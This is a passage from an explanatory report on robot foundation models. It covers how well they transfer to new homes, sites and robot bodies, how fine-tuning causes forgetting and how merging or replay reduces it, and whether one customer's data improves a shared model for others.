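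The comparison gives less clear evidence about transfer. A policy with a 9% success rate in new homes might make beds well in familiar rooms but fail elsewhere, which would mean that pretraining helped the robot cope with new sites. Or it might make beds badly everywhere, which would mean that pretraining mainly taught the robot how to make a bed. Running both policies in the rooms where Figure recorded the chore data would show how much each one's success rate drops in new homes, and so which explanation is right.

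Helix 2.5 can also be compared with Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which needed data from the place where it was going to work. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in thirty unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did at its single site, with half as much chore data. A customer who was satisfied with Helix 02 could therefore use Helix 2.5 without a recording visit. But Figure changed the model as well as the data, so the result doesn't show how much a recording visit would add to Helix 2.5. The π0.5 experiment was a better test of the effect of local data, because it compared models of the same generation with and without it.

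The robot's speed varied by chore. In Figure's videos, it cleared a living room in about a minute and a half, and once missed an object and tried again from another angle. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) noted that the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

### Learning about places from people

Helix 2.5 learned from Index, a dataset of videos that people take of themselves doing physical work and upload through Figure's app. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 264,000 downloads of the app in 108 countries, and 373 different tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments per 1,000 hours of video. A thousand hours of Index therefore covers more environments than there are homes in π0.5's household robot data. Asking the residents of 116 homes to film themselves would also be much faster than sending a robot into each home.

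No chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of Index, but this is weak evidence that the chores were unfamiliar. The app receives 30 minutes of video every second, so even a small share of Index could be many hours. If Index held, for illustration, 100,000 hours, 1.9% would be 1,900 hours of bedmaking. The base model may have been trained on video of more beds than any robot team could record with its own machines.

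*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) examined when videos of people help in training robots. The researchers trained VLAs on these videos together with robot data, then tested the robots in settings that appeared only in the videos. The videos made little difference until the robot pretraining covered enough scenes, tasks and kinds of robot. After that, they nearly doubled performance in those settings. The researchers argue that varied pretraining leads the network to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in similar ways, so it can apply what it learns from one to the other.

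Figure's result doesn't quite fit with this. Helix 2.5 started from random weights and was pretrained only on Index, without varied robot data or a network trained on web images and text. Perhaps a very large collection of human recordings can substitute for both, or perhaps the chore data gave the model all the robot experience it needed. The two teams used different robots, tasks and amounts of data, so comparing their results can't show why they differ.

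The two results suggest that the warehouse company could prepare a new site more cheaply. Workers at the second warehouse could wear cameras for a week before the robot arrives. The recordings would show the local mailers, light and layout, and perhaps the invoice too. This would replace steering a robot through hundreds of parcels in each building, though someone would still have to train the model on the recordings.

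### Epoch AI's review and the results since

Rivière and Denain published their survey in February 2026, before π0.7 and Helix 2.5. They chose fourteen tasks in industry, homes and navigation, favouring those that matter economically, use skills valuable elsewhere and have enough public evidence to judge. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, whatever its shape, but excluded robots that follow a script or have a person steering them. They assessed that robot's reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new places and objects, then placed the task in one of five categories, from early research to production.

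Rivière and Denain's main finding on transfer is that developers seldom test it. They conclude from such cases that "Unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed." For example, Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door. The robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. Figure showed a humanoid sorting packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy, but didn't try it with other package types.

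The rule is sensible for a buyer, but a survey of public evidence can't distinguish a robot that fails in new places from one whose developer never published the test. The finding therefore describes what companies have shown, and the robots may be somewhat better than the survey implies. But a company with a good transfer result has a strong reason to publish it.

They made exceptions for folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home, and DYNA Robotics, a start-up, had its robots fold in an office lobby, a car park and a conference hall. Even here, they listed unsolved problems, such as operating an unfamiliar appliance or loading a nearly full dishwasher.

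The later results mostly strengthen the exceptions. Figure's three chores (folding towels, making beds and picking up toys) all fall under laundry or tidying. In February, Rivière and Denain had seen no sign that Figure's tidying robot could work in new locations, but the results from thirty homes are evidence that it can. They also include a success rate across many sites, which the earlier demonstrations lacked. π0.7 goes a little beyond the two exceptions, because it worked in unfamiliar kitchens and could load an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. None of these results affects Rivière and Denain's verdict on cable insertion, furniture assembly or unlocking doors.

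### Factories and warehouses

Most of these tests took place in homes. None of them took a model fine-tuned for one factory or warehouse and ran it unchanged in another, which a company with several buildings would want to see before buying a robot for each.

Homes are a natural place to test transfer because household robots can't do without it. Rivière and Denain observe that people won't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new pans or move the furniture. They consider a lack of transfer acceptable where the owner can design the environment around the robot, and a factory owner can keep the surroundings constant. Commercial warehouse robots, for example, pick thousands of kinds of object with a reliability that roboticists put at over 99%, but they work in stable surroundings and don't generalize across sites.

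The results from homes should carry over in part. Two warehouses that belong to one company probably resemble each other more than two family kitchens do, so a model that copes with thirty homes has already faced larger changes in layout and lighting. But warehouses need a much higher success rate. Making the bed 56% of the time might be acceptable in a home, while the same rate at a packing station would leave almost half the parcels for somebody else. Warehouses also have conveyor belts, label printers and stock software, which homes lack. These are part of the workflow, which the home tests hold constant.

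Running the first station's copy unchanged at the second would be a fairly quick test. Suppose the success rate is 99% at the first and 97% at the second, which would triple the number of spoiled parcels. About 760 attempts at each station would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. At one parcel a minute, that takes less than 13 hours per station. The engineers could then undo the six differences one at a time, starting with the camera, to find out which one caused the drop.

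### The same skill on another robot

Moving a policy to a different kind of robot changes what its outputs mean. Consider an arm with two links of equal length L and joint angles θ₁ and θ₂. The gripper's horizontal distance from the shoulder is

x = L cos θ₁ + L cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

A policy that has learned joint angles for one arm will reach too far on an arm with longer links. Angles that put the gripper at a mailer 45 centimetres away on an arm with 30-centimetre links will put it 60 centimetres away on an arm with 40-centimetre links. Developers can reduce this problem by having the policy choose where the gripper should go and letting each robot's own software work out the angles. But a longer arm may still have to approach from another side to keep its elbow from hitting a shelf.

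Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold T-shirts with UR5e arms, the industrial arms that Skrodelis used, although its training data contained no laundry folding on those arms. The model did about as well as expert operators who were steering the UR5e arms through the task for the first time.

The operators are a good comparison because they were skilled at steering robots but, like the model, had to adjust to this one's reach and grip. The model adjusted about as well as they did, which is remarkable because a shirt is soft and never lies the same way twice. Unlike a model with frozen weights, an operator improves over the next twenty shirts, so a laundry would want to know how π0.7 compares with a practised operator, or with a copy of the model fine-tuned on fifty folds from the new arms.

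The arms may not have been new to the model. The claim is only that it had never trained on folding with them, and Physical Intelligence had used UR5e arms in its data since π0. The test therefore combined a skill learned on other robots with arms the model may have known from other tasks. That kind of transfer would suit a customer with a common robot, but the test is weaker evidence about a newly designed one, such as Almond's Axol when it was new.

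Another approach is to collect training data without a robot arm. For *RDT2*, a model presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, people recorded more than 10,000 hours of household tasks with a handheld device. These recordings don't depend on the joints of any particular arm. The developers want the model to follow instructions on different robots without new training for each. GEN-1's pretraining is similar, but Generalist still relies on fine-tuning to fit the model to each robot.

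### One controller for many humanoids

The broadest test of transfer between robot bodies involves walking. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for humanoids of many designs. Engineers normally train a separate controller for each humanoid model, because a change in leg length or weight changes how the robot has to balance.

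The team trained the controller with reinforcement learning in simulation, on a large variety of invented robots. It started from a template humanoid and randomly changed the weight of its parts, the position of its joints and which joints could move. Purely random changes would produce impossible bodies, such as a shin whose weight distribution no real object could have. To prevent this, the team described each part by a matrix J, which combines its mass, its centre of mass and its resistance to turning. A real object always has a J that is positive definite, the matrix counterpart of a positive number. Any such matrix can be written as J = LLᵀ, and the team altered L instead of J:

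J′ = (UL)(UL)ᵀ

Here U is a random matrix that stretches, shifts or reweights the part. The result is always another possible object, just as squaring a random number to get a mass can't produce a negative one.

The controller also needs inputs and outputs that mean the same thing on every robot. The team gave it 32 numbered slots, one for each joint a humanoid might have. A left knee always goes in the same slot, and a robot without wrists leaves the wrist slots at zero. This covers robots with anywhere from 12 working joints, all in the legs, to 32. The network also receives a map of how the joints connect.

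Xue and colleagues then ran the controller on seven real humanoids without further training, and it worked on all of them. On twelve simulated humanoids, it reached about 85% of the performance of controllers trained for one robot each. When they fine-tuned it for a particular robot, it did up to 10% better than the specialist. The percentages compare the rewards used in training, which include things like holding the right speed and posture, so 85% doesn't mean the robot fell 15% of the time.

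The shared controller did well without retraining, but a fine-tuned copy of it did best. This partly supports both claims about shared models. For someone building a new humanoid, the controller can get the robot walking on its first day, and fine-tuning can then give better results than training from scratch would. Fine-tuning also takes little human effort here because it can run in simulation, where no one has to steer the robot or reset the scene.

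Packing parcels is a harder case than walking. The controller senses the robot's own joints and balance but has no cameras, and it follows external commands for speed, posture and gait. When the robots in the study handled objects, a person steered the arms while the controller kept the body upright. Walking depends mostly on the robot's own weight and joints, and a simulator can generate thousands of variations of these. Packing also depends on how a soft mailer bends around a particular gripper, and training on randomly generated bodies helps much less with that.

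## What fine-tuning does to the base model's general abilities

Broad training data accounts for much of a robot's ability to make beds in thirty unfamiliar homes. A customer's demonstrations are narrow, often showing one job at one table, recorded by one set of cameras. Fine-tuning on them usually makes the robot better at that job, but it can also erase other skills and make the robot dependent on the exact conditions in the recordings.

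### Why narrow training does damage

Fine-tuning lowers the model's average error on the station's recordings. If a change to some weights makes parcel packing slightly more accurate but ruins shirt folding, training will make that change, because the recordings contain no shirts and the error on them still falls. This loss of earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, happens often because many skills share the same weights.

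Narrow data also lets the policy learn shortcuts. If every recording has the same instruction, the policy can predict the demonstrator's movements while ignoring the instruction. If the mailer always lies beside a scratch on the table, the policy may use the scratch to find it. Both shortcuts give low error in training, but the first fails when the instruction changes and the second fails when the warehouse replaces the table.

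*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (Garg, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the first kind of shortcut in π0.5. On a two-armed robot, the unmodified model usually reached for the right object but never grasped it, probably because the grippers and cameras differed from those in pretraining. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube, the model could grasp. But when asked for an object that wasn't in the demonstrations, it reached for the right one only 40% of the time, down from 70%.

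The researchers then split the 30 demonstrations between a red and a green cube, with both in view each time, so the model needed the instruction to pick the right cube. On tasks that involved putting an object in a container, the robot now went to the right object 75% of the time, compared with 45% after training on the green cube alone. A customer could do the same at almost no cost by varying the instructions and objects while recording demonstrations.

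How much the damage matters depends on which abilities the fine-tuned copy has lost. The owner of a packing station won't care if the copy can no longer fold shirts, but will care if it fails with a taller shampoo bottle. Skrodelis's table-clearing policy had the second, more serious problem and never finished the task under any of the 17 changes. A copy can have either problem without the other, so a single success rate isn't enough to describe it.

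### Measuring both kinds of loss

*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) tested each policy separately on three things: the new task under the conditions in the demonstrations; the same task with changed objects, positions, backgrounds or cameras; and other tasks that the base model could already do.

In simulation, researchers pretrained π0 on 117 tasks and fine-tuned it on three new ones, such as putting two mugs on two plates, with about 45 demonstrations each. As training continued, the robot improved at the new task and got steadily worse at the old ones. With too much training, it got worse even at the new task under familiar conditions, probably because it could no longer recover from small mistakes that the demonstrators hadn't made. Every saved version of the model did much worse when the conditions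 changed.

With a lower learning rate, the model forgot its general abilities more slowly, but it also did worse on variations of the new task.

The team also fine-tuned a model to control a real robot arm on two tasks, wiping a whiteboard (50 demonstrations) and putting a plate in a drying rack (100 demonstrations). The existing methods they tried included LoRA, freezing the language part of the network, and mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning. These methods typically scored 70–80% under the demonstrated conditions and 30–50% when the conditions changed. A customer who tested the robot only under the demonstrated conditions would have missed the drop.

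### Averaging the weights

Yadav and colleagues propose a very simple remedy, called RETAIN. It takes a weighted average of the model before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ_base + αθ_tuned

Merging averages the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned copy as (1 − α)θ_base + αθ_tuned, so α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned copy. If Δ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, the average equals θ_base + αΔ, so an α between 0 and 1 keeps only part of that change. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model is as fast as the original.

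An example with one weight shows how an average can keep both sets of skills. Suppose the old tasks work best when the weight is 2 and the new task when it is 4. The error is the squared distance from the best value, and the robot completes a task if the error is below 2. At the average weight of 3, the error is 1 for both the old and new tasks, so the robot completes them all.

| Model | Weight | Error on old tasks | Error on new task |
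|---|---|---|---|
| Base (α = 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Merged, α = 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged, α = 0.75 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Only the model with α = 0.5 can do both the old tasks and the new one. Moving the weights halfway back from the fine-tuned model to the base model removes three quarters of the error on the old tasks, and raises the error on the new task to only a quarter of the base model's.

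Real networks have billions of weights, and the error can rise between two sets of weights that each work well. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives one that does neither job. According to earlier research on image models, the error tends to stay low along a straight line between copies fine-tuned from the same base. That research also suggests that merging might help with unfamiliar conditions because training tends to stop at the edge of a low-error region. Averaging moves the weights towards the middle, where the error is slightly higher on the training data but lower on new data. Yadav and colleagues favour this explanation but say they don't fully understand why merging works.

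They ruled out the simple explanation that merging is the same as stopping training early. The weights follow a strongly curved path during fine-tuning, so the average lies at a point that training never passes through.

### What merging gains and costs

On the real arm, the merged models scored more than 60% on the plate task and close to 80% on the whiteboard task under changed conditions. They also did about as well as the base model on other tasks, over 44 trials with 17 instructions. The scores include partial credit, such as 0.2 for picking up the plate, so 60% doesn't mean six plates in ten ended up in the rack. With ten trials per test, a customer can conclude little from small differences between methods, but an improvement from 30–50% to 60–80% on two tasks is encouraging.

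The team tested merging on a base model trained on 20,000 robot recordings, one trained on 76,000, and one that also had Physical Intelligence's own data. Merging made a similar difference for all three under familiar conditions, but under changed conditions it helped more when the base model had more pretraining data. A customer who pays for a broadly trained base model can therefore lose some of its benefit if it is fine-tuned without merging.

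A customer would still have to choose α by running the robot with several values, ideally with the kinds of change the customer expects at the station. For the real arm, the team tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in one changed scene and used the best value in two others; 0.5 usually worked well. In simulation, the best values were between 0.7 and 0.9, and a merged model too close to the base almost never completed the new task.

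Merged models also failed in their own ways. One kept trying to grasp a green plate until time ran out, and another dropped the eraser on the whiteboard instead of wiping with it. In a separate simulated test, *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) used merging while a model learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. The model's success rate averaged 66%, compared with 81% for ordinary training. Keeping the weights close to the base protects old skills but can make new ones harder to learn.

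Other groups protect the base model during training instead. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (July 2026) keeps a frozen copy of the original vision-language network and penalises the fine-tuned network when its internal representations move away from the copy's. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) addresses an earlier stage, when engineers turn a vision-language network into a robot model and it loses much of its ability with images and text. Its method restores these abilities by merging weights, again without further training.

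### Why some studies find almost no forgetting

A customer with several jobs for a robot might want to teach them to one copy of the model, one after another. Two studies from March 2026 suggest that large robot models can learn this way with almost no forgetting, while other studies from the same year report severe forgetting. Differences in training methods explain most of the disagreement.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested how well π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 kept earlier skills while learning sequences of ten simulated tasks. During each new task, the researchers mixed in stored data from earlier ones (replay). With about a fifth of the old data, the models lost almost nothing on average, while small policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 percentage points with the same amount of replay. Without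 old data, the large models lost most of their earlier skills.

The table gives the average number of percentage points lost on earlier tasks. A negative number means that later training improved them.

| Test | How the model learned | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, two simulated series | copying | 56 to 70 | −7 to −1 |
| GR00T N1.5, two simulated series | copying | 75 to 76 | 0 to 8 |
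| Nasiriany and colleagues, simulated kitchens | copying | 31 | not tested |
| Garg and colleagues, simulated | copying | 74 | 20 |
| Zhu and colleagues, real, one arm | copying | 81 | −1.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, real, two arms | copying | 69 | −1.9 |
| Hu and colleagues, simulated | reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, simulated | copying | 79 | not tested |

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot to stack bowls, hang up a cup, press a button, fold a towel and push a box, in that order. Afterwards, the robot scored 85 out of 100 on the box but 0 on the cup and 20 on the bowls. With replay, it averaged 97 across the five tasks and did equally well on five two-armed tasks.

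A small store of old recordings can be enough to prevent forgetting. When Zhu and colleagues drew a fifth of the training batches from old recordings, a store equal to 2% of one task's recordings, or about ten demonstrations, prevented forgetting on average. Drawing on the store too rarely caused problems, while drawing on it too often made new tasks harder to learn.

With replay, the shared copy outscored separate copies fine-tuned for each task, which averaged 87 on the one-armed tasks. The comparison isn't fair, because each separate copy had 4,000 training steps and the shared copy had 24,000 in total. Still, a customer with five jobs may not need five copies if it keeps a few recordings from each job.

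Even with replay, training on a new job can weaken skills the model already has. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, training on a one-armed task weakened the model's control of the idle arm. They had to increase the replay, draw two-armed recordings twice as often as one-armed ones, and keep the scaling of the movements fixed across tasks.

### Learning from practice instead of recordings

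Hu and colleagues found little forgetting without old data because their robots learned by reinforcement learning. Copying and reinforcement learning change the weights in different directions:

copying: E_D[∇ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)]

reinforcement learning: E_π[A ∇ log π_θ(a | o, ℓ)]

Here ∇ is the direction of weight change that increases the probability of movement a. Copying averages this direction over the customer's recordings D. It makes the recorded movements more probable even if the model would almost never have produced them, which can require large changes to the model. Reinforcement learning averages the direction over movements that the current policy π produces, weighted by their advantage A. It can only adjust how often the model makes movements it already makes, so the model tends to stay closer to the base.

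Reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. The models also used LoRA, and when the team trained all the weights instead, forgetting rose from 0.3 points to 41. A small network with 12 million weights also lost old skills and learned much less. Updates for a new task interfered less with old skills in the large model, perhaps because it has so many weights that most changes have little effect on those skills.

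Reinforcement learning is hard to use on real robots because it needs so much practice. The main model learned from about 50,000 simulated attempts, which would take more than 800 hours on a real robot at a minute each. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always protect other skills. Korniak and colleagues' model got worse at picking up other objects after practising a single task.

### How the measure affects the result

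Simulated tests may make forgetting look milder than it is. Zhu and colleagues point out that the tasks in a series are often very similar, and some may be in the pretraining data, so a high score can mean the model remembers the task from pretraining. Researchers also often scale the movements using data from the whole series, including tasks the robot shouldn't have been trained on yet.

The usual measure of forgetting counts percentage points lost rather than the share of a skill lost, so it understates forgetting in policies that had low success rates to begin with. A policy that falls from 90% to zero loses 90 points, while one that falls from 40% to zero loses only 40, although both have lost the skill entirely. Nasiriany and colleagues' model lost about three quarters of its ability on simple kitchen tasks, where its success rate fell from 41.5% to 10.6% after three rounds of training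 on longer tasks. Because that is a drop of only 30.9 points, the model appears in the table to have forgotten less than most.

A model can also score well on forgetting because it learned less in the first place. In the study of π0 and GR00T N1.5, a version of π0 trained from scratch showed no forgetting with replay, but it averaged only 66% success when it learned the tasks, compared with 86% for the pretrained version. A version pretrained on images and text but no robot data reached 90% and forgot almost nothing, so robot pretraining wasn't needed to prevent forgetting in these simulated tasks.

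The same study found that a model that fails a task it once learned may not have completely forgotten it. When the researchers retrained π0 on a task it had lost, it regained its best performance in about 6–10% of the original training steps. A small policy trained from scratch often needed more steps than it had the first time. A customer's copy that has lost a task could therefore be quick to retrain, if somebody has kept the recordings.

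### Replay without the old recordings

Customers usually can't replay a base model's pretraining data, because its developer keeps the data private. As a substitute, Garg and colleagues recorded the unmodified π0.5 attempting various pick-and-place tasks on their robot. They then fine-tuned the model on these recordings together with 2.2 minutes of human demonstrations of picking up cubes.

The robot never successfully grasped an object in its own attempts, but it did move towards the right object and then the right container. After training on both these attempts and the human demonstrations, it completed 55% of the pick-and-place tasks, compared with none after training on the demonstrations alone. Its success rate at picking up the cubes rose from 65% to 90%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

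In simulation, where the model had first learned ten tasks properly, fine-tuning on two new ones cut its success on the old tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%. Adding ten of the model's own attempts at each old task to the training data raised this to 70.6%. The method takes some robot time and supervision, since on the real robot people had to choose the tasks and discard unsafe or irrelevant attempts. In one test, training with poorly filtered attempts gave a worse result than training on human demonstrations alone.

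### Fewer steps and more improvisation

If damage grows with the amount of training, a base model that needs very little fine-tuning should keep more of its abilities. Generalist reports something like this with GEN-1.5, which it fine-tuned on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. When the robot was given a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned for a single step on putting a block in a bowl, removed a sheet of paper covering the bowl.

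Generalist says such improvisation is stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps, "presumably" because the model stays closer to its pretraining. That fits with the weights changing by less than 0.15% after ten steps, and with the merging results, where staying closer to the base model also helped robots cope with changes.

The evidence consists of selected examples, though, and Generalist hasn't published how often copies with different amounts of training improvise in the same situations. A lightly trained copy may also make more mistakes, giving it more chances to show a recovery. The small change in the weights isn't conclusive either, because the same ten steps were enough to teach the robot new tasks. A controlled test would fine-tune copies for one, ten, a hundred and a thousand steps on the same data, give them the same obstacles, and have scorers count successes without knowing which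 copy was running.

Customers may not always want a robot to go beyond the task it was trained on. Some copies trained only to put one block in one bowl began sorting blocks by colour. At a packing station, a robot that sorted socks by colour instead of packing them would delay the order.

### When the base model is replaced

Generalist replaced its base model twice in the nine months after it announced GEN-0. A warehouse with 12 fine-tuned copies of GEN-0 would have had to fine-tune 24 new ones to keep up with both replacements.

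Engineers have to train the new base model on the station's recordings again, because the warehouse can't simply add its old weight changes (Δ) to it. Those changes were fitted to the old model, and the same weight may do something different in the new one, or may not exist if the network has a new design. Old corrections may also help less, since people made them where the old copy failed and the new one may fail elsewhere.

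Training may soon take minutes, but each new copy still needs testing on the robot, which adds to the cost. A better base model can also bring new faults, such as the long pauses in some of Toyota's fine-tuned policies, which seem to come from their pretraining data. The warehouse could keep its old copies if they work well, but it would miss the improvements. If it rents the model, it would also depend on the provider to keep the old version running.

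Using one copy for all twelve jobs would reduce the number of models to retrain, but not necessarily the amount of testing. Adding a thirteenth job to a shared copy could make any of the other twelve worse, so somebody has to check them all. With separate copies, the new job can't affect the others.

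## Whether one customer's data improves the shared model

Customers have to fine-tune and test again with each new base model, but that model may have learned from data their robots recorded while running the old one. Sellers of shared models claim that every deployment produces data that improves the base model, so the next customer needs less data of its own. The Robot Report (2025) quotes Lindon Gao, chief executive of DYNA Robotics, as saying that the company's models "continuously improve with each customer deployment" and now work in new environments with no additional data. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop a data flywheel because a better model leads to more deployments, which produce more data.

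Suppose warehouse A has used a packing robot for a year when warehouse B, which belongs to a competitor, buys the same service. A's year of work helps B only if four links hold:

1. A's robots record their work in a form that training can use.
2. A's contract lets the provider train the shared model on the recordings.
3. The provider puts them into pretraining, and not just into A's own copy.
4. The new base model does better at B's job.

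An experiment could test the fourth link by pretraining two base models that differ only in whether they include A's data, and then fine-tuning both on the same recordings from B. If S_B is the success rate at B, the benefit is

G(A→B) = S_B(with A's data) − S_B(without A's data)

The sellers claim that customer A's data improves the model for customer B, a benefit written G(A→B). The benefit to A itself, G(A→A), could be large even if G(A→B) were zero or negative.

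### Recordings from working robots

Several companies already train shared models on data from customers' sites. Sereact, which makes warehouse robots, continuously collects recordings across its deployments. *Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its model on these recordings together with public datasets, steered demonstrations and synthetic data. In June 2026, the humanoid maker Apptronik said that data it collects at customers such as Mercedes-Benz and the logistics firm GXO helps train Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models. At these companies, at least, the first three links seem to hold for some customers.

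The fourth is harder to judge from what the companies publish. Cortex 2.0 beat other robot models on four tasks, including sorting screws and unpacking shoeboxes, but those models differ from it in design as well as data. Path Robotics says on its *Obsidian* page that it gathered tens of millions of inches of welds to train on over eight years. That total includes welds from both customers' cells and the company's internal data farm, so it isn't clear how much the customers contributed.

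A recording is more useful if a person or a machine has marked whether the job succeeded. *Physical AI* says that data flywheels have worked best where robots can easily detect success. In one project it cites, robots attempted more than 580,000 grasps, and the resulting policy picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time. A robot can check a grasp by looking at what is in its gripper. A packed parcel is harder to check, because it may be neatly packed but carry the label for another order. Sereact takes some of its records of success and failure from the operating data of its deployed robots, and uses them to train a network that scores possible movements before a robot makes them.

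Ordinary work also produces few examples of any one problem. In *Deep RL at Scale* (2023), Google researchers describe 23 robots that sorted waste in three office buildings. The amount of waste was limited, and many of the situations the robots met were unlikely to occur again. The team therefore rebuilt the most common ones in practice rooms so the robots could attempt them repeatedly. The researchers got training data from the deployment and also learned from it what to practise. Physical Intelligence gives a similar reason for opening the Pi API, since customers' use shows the company where its models fall short. A provider can learn this without adding any customer recordings to pretraining.

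### Laundry at Weave and parcels at Ultra

The most direct evidence about customer data comes from two deployments that Physical Intelligence described in February 2026. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco, and Ultra's pack online orders in working warehouses. Each partner wrote an account of its deployment, and Physical Intelligence published both on its website. Both partners build products on the company's models, so neither is a disinterested tester, though they know their own sites well enough to recognize poor performance there.

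Each partner compared two fine-tuned copies of π0.6, one from a base model pretrained with the partner's data and one from a base model pretrained without it. At Weave, including the data reduced missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50%, both measured per full load of laundry. Weave counted a missed grasp only when the robot missed at least twice in a row. At Ultra, including the data increased the number of items packed per hour. Ultra shows the result on a chart with 95% confidence intervals. The chart's scale runs from 125 to 175 items an hour, so the increase would be at most 40%.

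The gains are a little surprising, because fine-tuning, which both copies also had, might be expected to teach the model everything useful in the partner's recordings. Perhaps the model learns more from laundry recordings when it trains on them alongside thousands of other tasks. But it's unclear from either account whether the two copies trained on the same recordings overall. If pretraining included laundry recordings that the fine-tuning set lacked, the better copy may have improved just because it had more laundry data.

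Weave also doesn't say how many loads it counted. Suppose the robot needed 16 interventions in one load without the data and 8 in one load with it. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time. If the averages were the same over five loads each, for totals of 80 and 40 interventions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The accounts also don't say how much data each partner contributed, which a customer would want to know before deciding whether a few weeks of its own recordings could make a similar difference.

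Ultra's account includes a video of a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If autonomy here means the share of time without human help, as it does for Weave, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how much Ultra's data contributed, because the caption doesn't specify whether this copy of the model was pretrained with that data, and there is no matching shift for the other copy.

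Both experiments measured G(A→A), and Weave and Ultra each benefited from their own data. Neither partner reports trying a base model that included the other's data. That test would have been informative because clothes and plastic mailers are both soft and change shape when a gripper pulls them. Either result would have been better evidence about the next customer than another improvement at the laundromat.

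### Help from other robots and other places

No company appears to have published G(A→B) for two separate customers. The nearest test is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which pooled the practice of up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. Researchers first trained π0 on demonstrations and human corrections for each of five tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or packing a phone into its box with the charger, cable and manual. The robots then practised by themselves while operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

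When a robot failed, a program took a clip of up to three seconds from shortly before the end of the recording. It searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and training then used those moments more often. If one robot repeatedly failed to pick up a charger, the shared policy could learn from another robot that had succeeded.

Data from some robots clearly improved performance on others. On two robots that had supplied no data, average success over the five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, with 60 trials per task on each robot. On the phone task, the policy failed 25 of 120 trials before the practice, 16 after practice with 16 robots, and 2 after practice with 96.

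Each robot practised for the same length of time whatever the fleet's size, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The improvement may therefore come from the amount of data, the variety among the robots, or both. The test robots were the same type of robot as the others and did the same tasks. Two customers' robots would be this similar only if the customers bought the same type for nearly identical jobs, and even then their buildings and products would differ.

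Smaller fleets didn't always benefit. With eight robots, practice made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that eight robots may produce too few successful attempts to match the different ways of failing. A customer with only a few robots could have the same problem, so it has more reason than a large customer to want other companies' data.

Other fleet experiments suggest the same but don't isolate the effect. *SOP* (2026) reports that performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots sending experience to one central learner. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a single policy on the pooled experience of 16 robots doing eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, and it averaged 95% success. Because the policy was trained on all the tasks together, the average doesn't show whether the tea-making data improved grocery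 restocking.

The π0.5 experiment in about a hundred homes also supports the claim, since data from other homes almost made up for having none from the test homes. But Physical Intelligence chose those homes and recorded the data for training, whereas a customer's robots record whatever tasks the customer needs done. DYNA's evidence does come from customers. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that DYNA's Dyna-1 model folded napkins at a customer's site where it had never trained. But the model may have worked there because of DYNA's own data. Measuring what earlier customers' recordings added would require comparing it with a version trained without them.

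The benefit may also be easy to miss. When Lin and colleagues added recordings from other kinds of robot, their policies coped better with changed conditions, unfamiliar tasks and instructions, but success under familiar conditions did not change by a statistically significant amount. If customer data has the same effect, warehouse B might notice the benefit only when something changes, such as when a new brand of mailer arrives. A short trial under normal conditions would then underestimate G(A→B).

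### When extra data does not help

Adding data can also make a policy worse, and data for the same job can be riskier than data for a different one. *Imperfection for Precision* (2026) trained policies for three high-precision tasks on real robots. Mixing in imprecise recordings of the same task substantially lowered success on all three. Recordings of other tasks harmed precision much less, probably because the model could treat them as separate jobs. Careless parcel-handling recordings from one customer could therefore harm warehouse B's results more than another customer's laundry recordings would. However, the experiment mixed the data directly into training for the task, and fine-tuning on B's careful recordings afterwards might undo some of the harm.

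Differences in equipment can stop data from helping at all. In *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a humanoid whose maker had replaced its cameras and gripper. They fine-tuned π0.5 for the new version with and without recordings from the old one, and ran 60 trials of each policy. Two customers with similar arms but different grippers would face much the same problem.

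| Task and recordings from the new version | New recordings only | With old recordings added |
|---|---|---|
| Flower into vase, 4.3 hours, early batch | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Flower into vase, 15.6 hours, refined batch | 23.3% | 86.7% |
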